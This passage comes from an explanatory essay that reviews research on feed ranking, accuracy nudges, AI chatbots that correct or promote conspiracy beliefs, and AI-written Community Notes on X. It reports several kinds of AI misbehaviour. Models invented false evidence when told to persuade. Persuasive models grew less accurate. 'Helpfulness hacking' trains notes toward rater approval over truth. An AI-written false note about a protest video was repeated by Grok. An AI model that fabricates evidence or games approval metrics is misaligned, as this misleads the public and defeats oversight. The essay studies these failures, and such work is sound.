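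Judging a post's tone is also much easier than checking its facts. A model can detect an insult from the text alone, but it needs the county's records to check a claim that a candidate got zero votes. This is probably one reason these experiments targeted hostility rather than falsehood.

Researchers have tested some of the classifiers better than others. Piccardi and colleagues' model agreed with trained human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. Diverse Approval used GPT-4o-mini to predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. A post qualified if it got at least 3 from both. Stray and colleagues didn't systematically validate these predictions, so the feed's weak result may reflect inaccurate predictions and doesn't show that real approval from both sides is a poor signal.

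In June 2025, X began a pilot using real approval. It showed some Community Notes contributors a label on posts whose early likes came from people who usually disagree. This requires no language model, but a like still isn't evidence that a post is accurate. The pilot labeled the posts without ranking them higher, so it was a much smaller change than those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

Classifiers could also give users more control over their feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes earlier work in which people could re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. That is close to the freedom Vitalik Buterin wanted for readers of Community Notes. This control would help people who want accurate information, but someone who wants material to use against the other party could choose a feed that supplies it.

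### Rewarding accuracy

Experiments on rewards address the question of truth more directly, because many of them measure what people share. They usually measure discernment, which is the percentage of true posts a person shares minus the percentage of false posts they share. Someone who shares 40% of true posts and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 10 points. If they shared only 20% of the false posts, their discernment would rise to 20 points.

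A like can mean that a post is true, funny or cruel to someone the reader dislikes. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023) added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to simulated platforms. Across six experiments with 951 participants, people distinguished true posts from false ones better with these buttons than with "like" and "dislike". Those who received trust and distrust as feedback became more discerning in what they shared. They also ended up with more accurate beliefs, which none of the large feed experiments achieved.

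The idea would cost little to implement and needs no AI. But participants on a simulated platform have no followers to please and earn nothing from their posts. On X, many of Pratt's supporters might have pressed "trust" on the rumor and "distrust" on the correction. A platform could count such reactions only when they came from people who usually disagree with each other, but then it would face the same deadlocks as Community Notes.

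Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that rewards such as likes and comments train people to share whatever gets attention, until they do it without thinking about whether it's true. Across their studies, which had 2,476 participants in total, the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared. These participants also shared stories that went against their own politics, which is hard to explain if political loyalty is the main motive.

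In the final study, some participants earned points for accurate sharing, and they went on sharing more accurately after the points stopped. But the study was short, and real platforms would keep rewarding the old habit with likes. Neither group of researchers tested changing what platforms pay, which matters for accounts like those that earned money while spreading the Pratt rumor.

Accuracy prompts are a lighter intervention. The platform asks a user whether one headline is accurate, to encourage her to consider accuracy when she decides what to share next. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* that such a prompt made people more discerning about Covid headlines.

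*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) reports an attempt to replicate an earlier study of accuracy prompts. The first 701 participants showed no effect, but a small effect appeared after the researchers added another 882. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) draws on more data, pooling 20 experiments by the original research group with 26,863 participants in total. It found that prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10%.

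The effect is probably real but small, and most of these experiments asked people what they would share rather than observing what they shared. In one well-known field test, reported in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars and asked them to rate a single headline. The average quality of the news sources those users shared afterwards rose slightly.

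As with notes, a small effect on each person can grow as a post spreads. In the earlier example of a post with 200 reposts, prompts that made everyone 10% less likely to repost would cut the total by 18%, to about 164, if people didn't start ignoring the prompts.

A prompt gives people no new information, though, so it can stop someone from sharing a claim she would doubt if she thought about it, but not one she would still believe. Most voters who believed the Pratt screenshot would have answered that it was accurate and shared it anyway.

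### Simulated users

These experiments may have found small effects because the problem has a deeper cause than ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue this in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, using a simulated platform. GPT-4o-mini played 500 users whose ages, politics, religion and interests came from a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

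The platform soon developed familiar problems. Users mostly followed people from their own party, and a tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users also attracted slightly more attention. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six redesigns, in more extreme forms than a company would plausibly adopt.

The index of partisan clustering is −1 if every follow stays within a party and +1 if every follow crosses party lines. It averaged −0.84 on the basic platform, which means that about 8% of follows crossed party lines. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced clustering the most, to −0.74, or about 13% of follows crossing. This redesign also weakened the link between partisanship and attention, but it concentrated attention on a narrow set of posts. Showing people more posts from the other party had almost no effect, and the same was true of hiding users' biographies.

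A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly. Inequality in follower counts, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But clustering didn't improve, and partisan users gained an even larger advantage.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the trouble comes from the basic cycle of social media, in which people repost what provokes them and then follow whoever they see reposted, and that it arises even without recommendation algorithms. But half of every timeline on their basic platform came from heavily reposted content by strangers, which is a simple kind of engagement ranking. When they removed this ranking, much of the inequality in attention went away. Their results therefore support the claim that ranking isn't the main cause of partisan clustering, but suggest it is an important cause of unequal attention.

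The simulation also doesn't measure whether users believe or share false claims. Even if its results are correct, a platform's users could stay as clustered as before and still believe or share fewer false claims.

These results can be trusted only to the extent that language models behave like people. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes the field as facing "a validation crisis", because many researchers check only whether simulated behavior looks plausible. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), 20,000 simulated users received messages about voting, and the effects were about ten times as large as those in a well-known experiment on people.

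In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts and tried several ways to draw attention to news. News received 7.6% of the users' likes, comments, reposts and follows when two news posts were inserted at random positions, and 40.8% when the two posts were at or near the top.

That second figure amounts to about 1.6 actions on news each time a user opened the feed, or around 0.8 for each promoted post. The real X users in Piccardi and colleagues' control groups liked about 5% of the posts they saw and reposted fewer than 1%. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, but surely not this much more. Li and colleagues checked their results for inserting news against a human study, and the direction matched. That comparison didn't cover moving posts to the top, which had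 by far the largest effect.

Larooij and Törnberg's redesigns might do more in reality than in simulation, even though simulations exaggerate. A model that exaggerates how people react to a post may also exaggerate how strictly partisans stick together, which would make the redesigns look weaker than they are.

A simulation that used no language models gave a different result for chronological feeds. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a statistical model to Italian Twitter users' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then changed its settings to imitate new designs. A simulated chronological feed reduced segregation between audiences in every month they studied. Accuracy prompts left segregation essentially unchanged, but their purpose is to reduce the sharing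 of falsehoods, which the model doesn't track.

The two simulations define segregation differently, one by who follows whom and the other by which public figures share an audience, so both could be right. Pisani and colleagues' simulation at least starts from what real users did, although its estimates of segregation correlate only moderately with the real figures (0.61).

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a more modest use for simulated people, comparing possible interventions to pick the most promising one without relying on the size of its effect. That could save a lot of money. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people and spend over $400,000 on recruitment to test five feeds, so a simulation would be worth running even if it only ruled out the worst candidates.

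## Whether AI chatbots and mediators improve beliefs

Changing a social media feed requires either the platform's cooperation or volunteers willing to install software. People can ask a chatbot whether a claim is true without either, so AI might improve their beliefs without any reform of social media. The effect could depend on how good the model is, what its operator tells it to do, or who chooses to ask, and progress in AI directly improves only the model.

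### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence is an experiment on conspiracy beliefs that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. A language model summarized the belief in a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then argued against the theory over several rounds, responding to the participant's reasons, and the participant rated the statement again. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

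In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report that the effects in the two original experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, and say they had not changed substantively two months later. The five redesigned feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced hostility by only 0.027 standard deviations. The comparison favors the chatbot because it had to change one belief the person had just explained to it, while the feeds were meant to change a general attitude.

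*Just the Facts* is an attempt to find out why the conversations work. In the first of two new experiments, GPT-4 talked to 1,290 Americans, and the researchers changed one feature at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
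| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differs reliably from the standard one. There the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Instructions that take away the evidence therefore matter a great deal. The other changes may matter a little too, since the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect.

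The second experiment used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in the control group, and 23% of those who had leaned toward believing their theory ended up leaning against it. The fall was bigger than in the first experiment. A better model might explain this, but so might differences between the samples, because the researchers recruited them separately and balanced only the second by party.

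A single message tailored to the person's reasons achieved about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This is encouraging for people who write corrections, although a Community Note is limited to 280 characters and has to answer everyone's reasons at once. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might persuade just as well as chatbots if they could supply comparable evidence, but no person knows the evidence on every theory a stranger might bring up.

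Deference to AI doesn't seem to explain the results. Across three experiments, people with low trust in AI still moved by about 11 points. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased.

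These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view that motives are what limits collective truth-seeking. Even people who called their theory very important to their worldview moved 9.8 points more than the control group. Everyone else moved 14.7 points more than the control group, and the difference between these two effects isn't statistically significant.

However, the participants had signed up for a paid study without knowing its subject, and few left once they found out. Outside a study, a believer has to want the conversation. After subtracting the control group's 1.5%, the AI moved about 22% of believers across the midpoint. If only 5% of believers would have such a conversation unpaid, the AI would move about 1% of all believers. Under these assumptions, participation is the main limit, because a model twice as persuasive would raise the total to about 2%, while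 getting half of all believers to take part would raise it to 11%.

### The same skill in reverse

If chatbots persuade people mainly with facts, they might also persuade them with invented facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

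| Model | AI told to argue for the theory | AI told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage unless the instructions gave it one. The standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as willingly as the version without safeguards.

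Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when the researchers told it to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. The researchers had allowed all four models to invent evidence, but only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. All four were among the most advanced models of the time, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them to behave rather than from their capabilities.

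Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to mislead by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to correct. In some conversations it began by listing accurate facts in support of the theory and ended up arguing against it. But it still raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points on average, because a careful selection of true facts can mislead. A system that checks claims one at a time would miss this, as it would miss selective coverage in a newspaper.

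People also can't rely on their own impressions to tell whether an AI is misleading them. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than the honest AI's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one. This gives some support to Forethought's worry about training AI on whatever people find helpful.

Two findings are more reassuring. In the first experiment, the AI then corrected its false claims in a second conversation, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started, though people misled outside an experiment don't get such a correction. Honest conversations also had a much larger effect than misleading ones when participants drafted a social media post about their theory. The share who said they would probably publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after an honest conversation.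 After a misleading one, it rose by at most nine points with any model, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, though these posts were hypothetical.

### More persuasive, less accurate

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100.

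Larger models persuaded better, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

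Building persuasive AI doesn't require a large company either. The researchers had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is also now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

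Of the models' claims, 81% were rated accurate, but the changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it concentrated on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with every persuasive feature they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation (16.0% of 5.6).

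The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 22 claims instead of six may run out of good ones. Training models to copy earlier successful conversations made them more accurate without changing how persuasive they were.

The effects also faded faster than in the conspiracy experiments. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. This may be because people continue to reject a claim once it has been refuted, while news and friends keep influencing their political views. Most of the statements were about policy, where no answer is simply true, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement.

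Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with an AI outside a paid study. If they are right, this limits how many people both propagandists and educators can reach with chatbots.

### Asking Grok

X offers some evidence of what people do when nobody pays them. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks between February and September 2025. The total includes requests to a similar bot from Perplexity, an AI search company, and makes up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. (A later version of the paper counts 1.56 million.)

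Requests remained common in early 2026. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected a 10% sample of requests from January and February that used a few standard phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day.

Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. By October, only 3.3% of the questioned posts in the main sample had a public Community Note. Those notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

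Grok's accuracy is harder to measure. Wack and Warren report that Renault's team had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%), but many of these posts evidently had no clear verdict. On an earlier sample of 100 posts, versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. The way a company sets up a model can therefore affect its accuracy, even when the underlying technology is similar.

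About half of the posts that people questioned seem to have been true. Of those on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. In a sample, Perplexity's model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Someone who doubts a true post also has a false belief, but X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, even though volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the questioned posts. A chatbot can tell the user that a post is true, though only 30% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source that the user could check.

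Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. Both sides ask about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts, and both bots rate Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew the answer came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

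But in an earlier experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks by a popular model of the time could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). Better models may explain some of the difference in results, but the two experiments also used different material.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone except the person who asked, based on a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first three months. In the sample, 76.8% of users appeared only once, though some probably asked at other times. If a post gets a million views and a note appears after 63% of them, the note can still reach 370,000 viewers. If 50 people see the average Grok reply, it would take 7,400 replies to match that.

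Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected earlier trends forward and found that requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after Grok arrived. They had only three months of earlier data to project from, and something else could have caused the shortfall. If Grok did cause it, the public is losing some corrections that everyone could see because individuals are getting quick answers from Grok instead.

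### How well chatbots answer questions about the news

Audits of chatbots give very different impressions, partly because they test different things. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% contained major factual errors.

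Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, got much better results in February 2026. They asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC stories in six languages:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

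The questions came with five possible answers, which made them easier. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy was 16% to 17% lower on average. Sourcing didn't affect the score.

Model quality matters here, since GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, did far worse than the rest on the same questions. But more than 70% of the errors happened because a model found the wrong source or none at all. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. Models answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A more intelligent model won't necessarily fix this, because a journalist still has to write the local report and the search system has to find it.

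Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Giving the models selected evidence could improve their verdicts.

Questions that contain a mistake are a bigger problem. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle false detail to their questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model. One model accepted the false detail 64% of the time, the highest rate in the study. People who have already seen a false claim are the most likely to ask such questions.

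Chatbots did better with well-documented propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half were worded as if the story were true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the false claim about the monastery.

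NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, which many people would otherwise use. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did so more often, so using AI isn't an advantage in itself.

Results also vary with what an audit counts as failure. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A more capable model could have the same restrictions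 on what it may say.

### Helping divided groups agree

AI can also work with a whole group. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how public discussion can lead to agreement. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of the group writes down an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
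3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system selects one with broad predicted support.
4. The members criticize that draft, and the AI uses their comments to produce a revised statement.

The third step is much like the simulated jury in the Supernotes experiment, except that the model predicts how the actual members of the group will react.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system with 5,734 people. Participants found its statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those by human mediators. Groups became less divided after using the system, but groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not. The study also included a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*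 (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements about 56% of the time, and that these statements included dissenting views instead of just following the majority.

The 56% preference is modest, but the AI can serve many groups at once. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expects AI to allow structured discussions among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens. He also thinks democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern such discussions properly.

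People can agree on something false, though. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine gives participants no information and is designed on the assumption that they are already informed. Like bridging, it could therefore fail to filter out a myth that everyone in the group believes. This is a bigger problem for questions of fact than for questions of value, such as how to divide a budget.

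The system's results depend on the same three factors that matter for chatbots: a language model that can distinguish subtle differences of opinion, people willing to write out their views and read a draft, and a goal. Some critics object to the system's current goal, which is consensus. The researcher Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that pushing people toward it may conflict with their freedom to argue. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests an alternative, in which the AI states what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, and members then vote or negotiate. This would require different instructions but not necessarily a better model.

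The value of an agreement also depends on who takes part. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders who found common ground with the help of AI and bridging had already chosen to work for peace. The wider public on either side might reject the statements the peacebuilders agreed on.

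## Whether AI can take over the judging of notes

The Habermas Machine chooses a statement by predicting how each member of a group will react to it. Community Notes could similarly use a model's predictions in place of human ratings, which are now scarcer than notes.

AI might shorten the time health notes wait for a verdict. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied 30,791 of these notes on 25,484 posts. The first note took a median of 10.4 hours to arrive, and raters needed another 7.2 hours to reach a first verdict. They never reached one on 87.9% of the notes. AI writers can shorten the wait for a first note but not the wait for a verdict, which requires faster judging.

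### Predicting ratings or checking facts

An AI judge could predict how volunteers would rate a note, or it could check whether the note is true. The platform would show different notes depending on which method the judge used.

*Supernotes* simulates a jury with a model that estimates how likely each juror is to rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The program then runs the predicted ratings through the Community Notes formula, as if people had supplied them. This takes minutes at most, and it works on posts that few volunteers see.

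X's own AI writer already uses predictions like these to filter its drafts. In June 2026, its notes became public on only about a tenth of the posts for which it submitted one. If X had published every note that passed the filters, most would have lacked the raters' approval. The current filters therefore can't replace raters, although the predictions are better than this result suggests, because some notes failed only for lack of ratings and a stricter filter would have let fewer weak notes through.

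A few real ratings help a lot. Miller and colleagues found that the model used to decide when to delete a note becomes more accurate as ratings come in. With a similar model, a platform could publish promising notes after, say, five ratings instead of ten.

However, a model that predicts ratings also predicts when raters will deadlock. On the rumor about Spencer Pratt's votes, a perfect model would have predicted that raters would disagree, and would have held back all 51 accurate notes within minutes instead of days. To publish them, the judge would have had to check the facts instead of predicting ratings.

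Wu and colleagues built a judge that does some of this. It asks whether a note's sources are relevant, then whether the note represents them faithfully, and only then whether the note is helpful. GPT-4.1 answers the first two questions, and a smaller model trained on health notes answers the last. They tried it on 634 notes that raters had found helpful and 634 that raters had rejected:

| Share of notes that passed | Raters found helpful | Raters rejected |
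|---|---|---|
| Relevant sources | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Relevant sources, faithfully represented | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| All three tests | 73.2% | 5.5% |

The AI and the raters agreed on about 84% of the notes. Most disagreements were over notes the raters had approved. In one case, a post made a false claim about heart damage from Covid vaccines, and the approved note linked to a general page on heart disease that didn't mention vaccines.

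Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Their results show more directly that raters approve notes whose links don't support them, whatever the reason. A badly sourced note can still be true, and medical reviewers found 97.5% of a sample of vaccine notes entirely accurate. So being stricter than volunteers about sources doesn't make the AI a better judge of truth. Wu and colleagues advise against full automation for health claims and want a person to verify the evidence.

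### The case for leaving the decision to people

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. (Three of the nine authors work on Community Notes at X, which adopted this arrangement.) They argue that readers trust a note because people with different views approved it, regardless of who wrote it. If a company's model approved notes instead, Community Notes could become another form of the top-down fact-checking that much of the public distrusts.

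That is plausible, but they don't test it. In the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, people trusted a bare label from community fact-checkers no more than one from experts. But nobody saw a machine-approved note, and readers might react differently to one.

Li and colleagues list four risks of letting AI write notes:

- AI may learn to write polished notes that raters like but that aren't accurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking".
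- Volunteers may lose interest if machines do most of the writing.
- AI notes may all drift towards one bland, inoffensive style.
- The volume of notes may overwhelm the raters.

AI judging would remove the last risk but probably make the others worse. For example, volunteers would have even less reason to take part if they no longer decided anything.

They would rather help raters get through more notes. One AI could argue against a note while another defends it, leaving the rater to decide which was right. Software could group near-identical notes so that raters don't have to read the same argument several times. It could also reuse an approved note when the same claim appears in new words. Some evidence supports using AI as a critic. De and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which AI feedback improved human-written notes most when it was argumentative. But a rater who relies on an AI's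 summary of the evidence is letting the AI do part of the judging.

### Why approval can part from truth

Li and colleagues also propose training AI writers on the raters' judgments. A simulated jury would score each draft, and training would make the writer more likely to produce high-scoring notes. This process doesn't check facts directly, so accuracy matters only to the extent that it affects ratings.

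Suppose the evidence on a post is thin. A cautious note that says so wins approval from 40% of raters. A confident but false note with impressive links wins approval from 70% of raters who don't open the links and from none of those who do. If 20% of raters open them, the false note gets 0.8 × 70% = 56% approval, and training favors it. If 60% open them, it gets only 28%, and training favors the cautious note. With these invented numbers, the writer learns to prefer the honest note only if at least 43% of raters open the links.

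This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for powerful tools that steer people away from the truth in ways nobody detects.

On X, raters liked AI notes more than human notes but didn't seem to find them more accurate. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, they gave AI notes more credit for their sources and neutral language. Among raters who criticized a note, 24.0% called the AI note incorrect and 22.6% called the human note incorrect, a difference that isn't statistically significant. These figures measure only what raters believed. They aren't evidence of deception, since the AI notes cited more credible outlets on average.

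The danger would grow if an AI trained on the same ratings also judged the notes. The writer could then learn to produce notes that the judge wrongly approves, and there would be no new human ratings to reveal the mistakes.

### The "No Kings" video

A mistake in October 2025 shows what can go wrong even when people keep the final say. MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of the huge crowd that filled Boston Common on October 18 for a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. The AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying the video came from a 2017 protest. Thomas Copeland (2025), of the BBC's verification team, reports that none of the note's three links supported that.

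X hadn't published the note. Only contributors could see it, labelled as not shown on X and needing ratings. But people shared screenshots of it, and Grok repeated the false claim to users, apparently because it had read the draft. One widely shared post called the broadcast "the biggest FRAUD in American history". Thompson (2025) shows in an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories that the draft itself had described the Boston rally as a large event with tens of thousands of people.

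Senator Ted Cruz then accused Democrats of "dishonestly" sharing a video from 2017. PolitiFact, another fact-checking site, rated his statement false and later noted that his post was no longer available. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the AI writer eventually posted a new note acknowledging its error, with a screenshot of the old note.

Human judging worked in the narrow sense that the note never appeared under the video. CJR found that raters had also stopped AI notes that failed to account for Trump being president again. But the draft caused harm before raters reached a verdict. X could reduce that risk without a better model by keeping unrated notes out of Grok's sources.

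An AI judge that opened the links would probably have rejected the draft. But Grok treated it as good evidence. The computer scientist Peter Bentley told the BBC that chatbots make mistakes about new footage because the available data are too limited or inaccurate. A model that judges notes about breaking news has the same problem as a model that writes them. Journalists supplied the missing evidence by searching for earlier copies of the video and matching its tents and stage to local broadcasts. Grok corrected itself after one of them posted about it.

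### A few writers with similar blind spots

By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of the public notes. Indicator worries that a few hobbyists and researchers now have this power, and that their programs' settings affect which topics and languages get notes. Control is even more concentrated than the number of accounts suggests. X's own team runs the Community Writer through several accounts, and it alone wrote 52% of the public notes in June.

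Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, answers that people clearly value the AI notes, since more and more of them appear. That is a fair reply to doubts about their quality, but raters can reject only the notes they see, so ratings won't show when the leading programs all ignore a subject. Human writers still fill some of the gaps. Miller and colleagues found that 30% of posts with a public note had no AI-written proposal.

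Adding more AI models may not bring much variety, because different models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

When n judges make errors of similar size, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, averaging their answers is only as useful as averaging those of

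n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table uses 0.77 for AI and 0.2 for people:

| Judges consulted | Independent AI judges they are worth | Independent people they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

A hundred AI judges would barely improve on one, while a hundred people would be worth almost five independent judges. Simulated jurors may have different politics, but if one model generates them all, they share its factual errors.

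The table doesn't show how accurate each judge is. One careful model could still be more accurate than a hundred people who don't open the links. The correlations also come from forecasting, so they could be different for judging notes.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models are especially likely to make the same errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Wu and colleagues' AI judge passed far more notes by OpenAI's o3 than by people, but this result calls for caution because the judge's first two tests used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. However, human reviewers preferred o3's notes in 87 of 100 comparisons, so bias toward a related model can't explain the whole difference.

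People's judgments may also be growing less independent of AI. In the field study, 2.6% of human-written notes cited Grok's account on X.

### Raters who cheat

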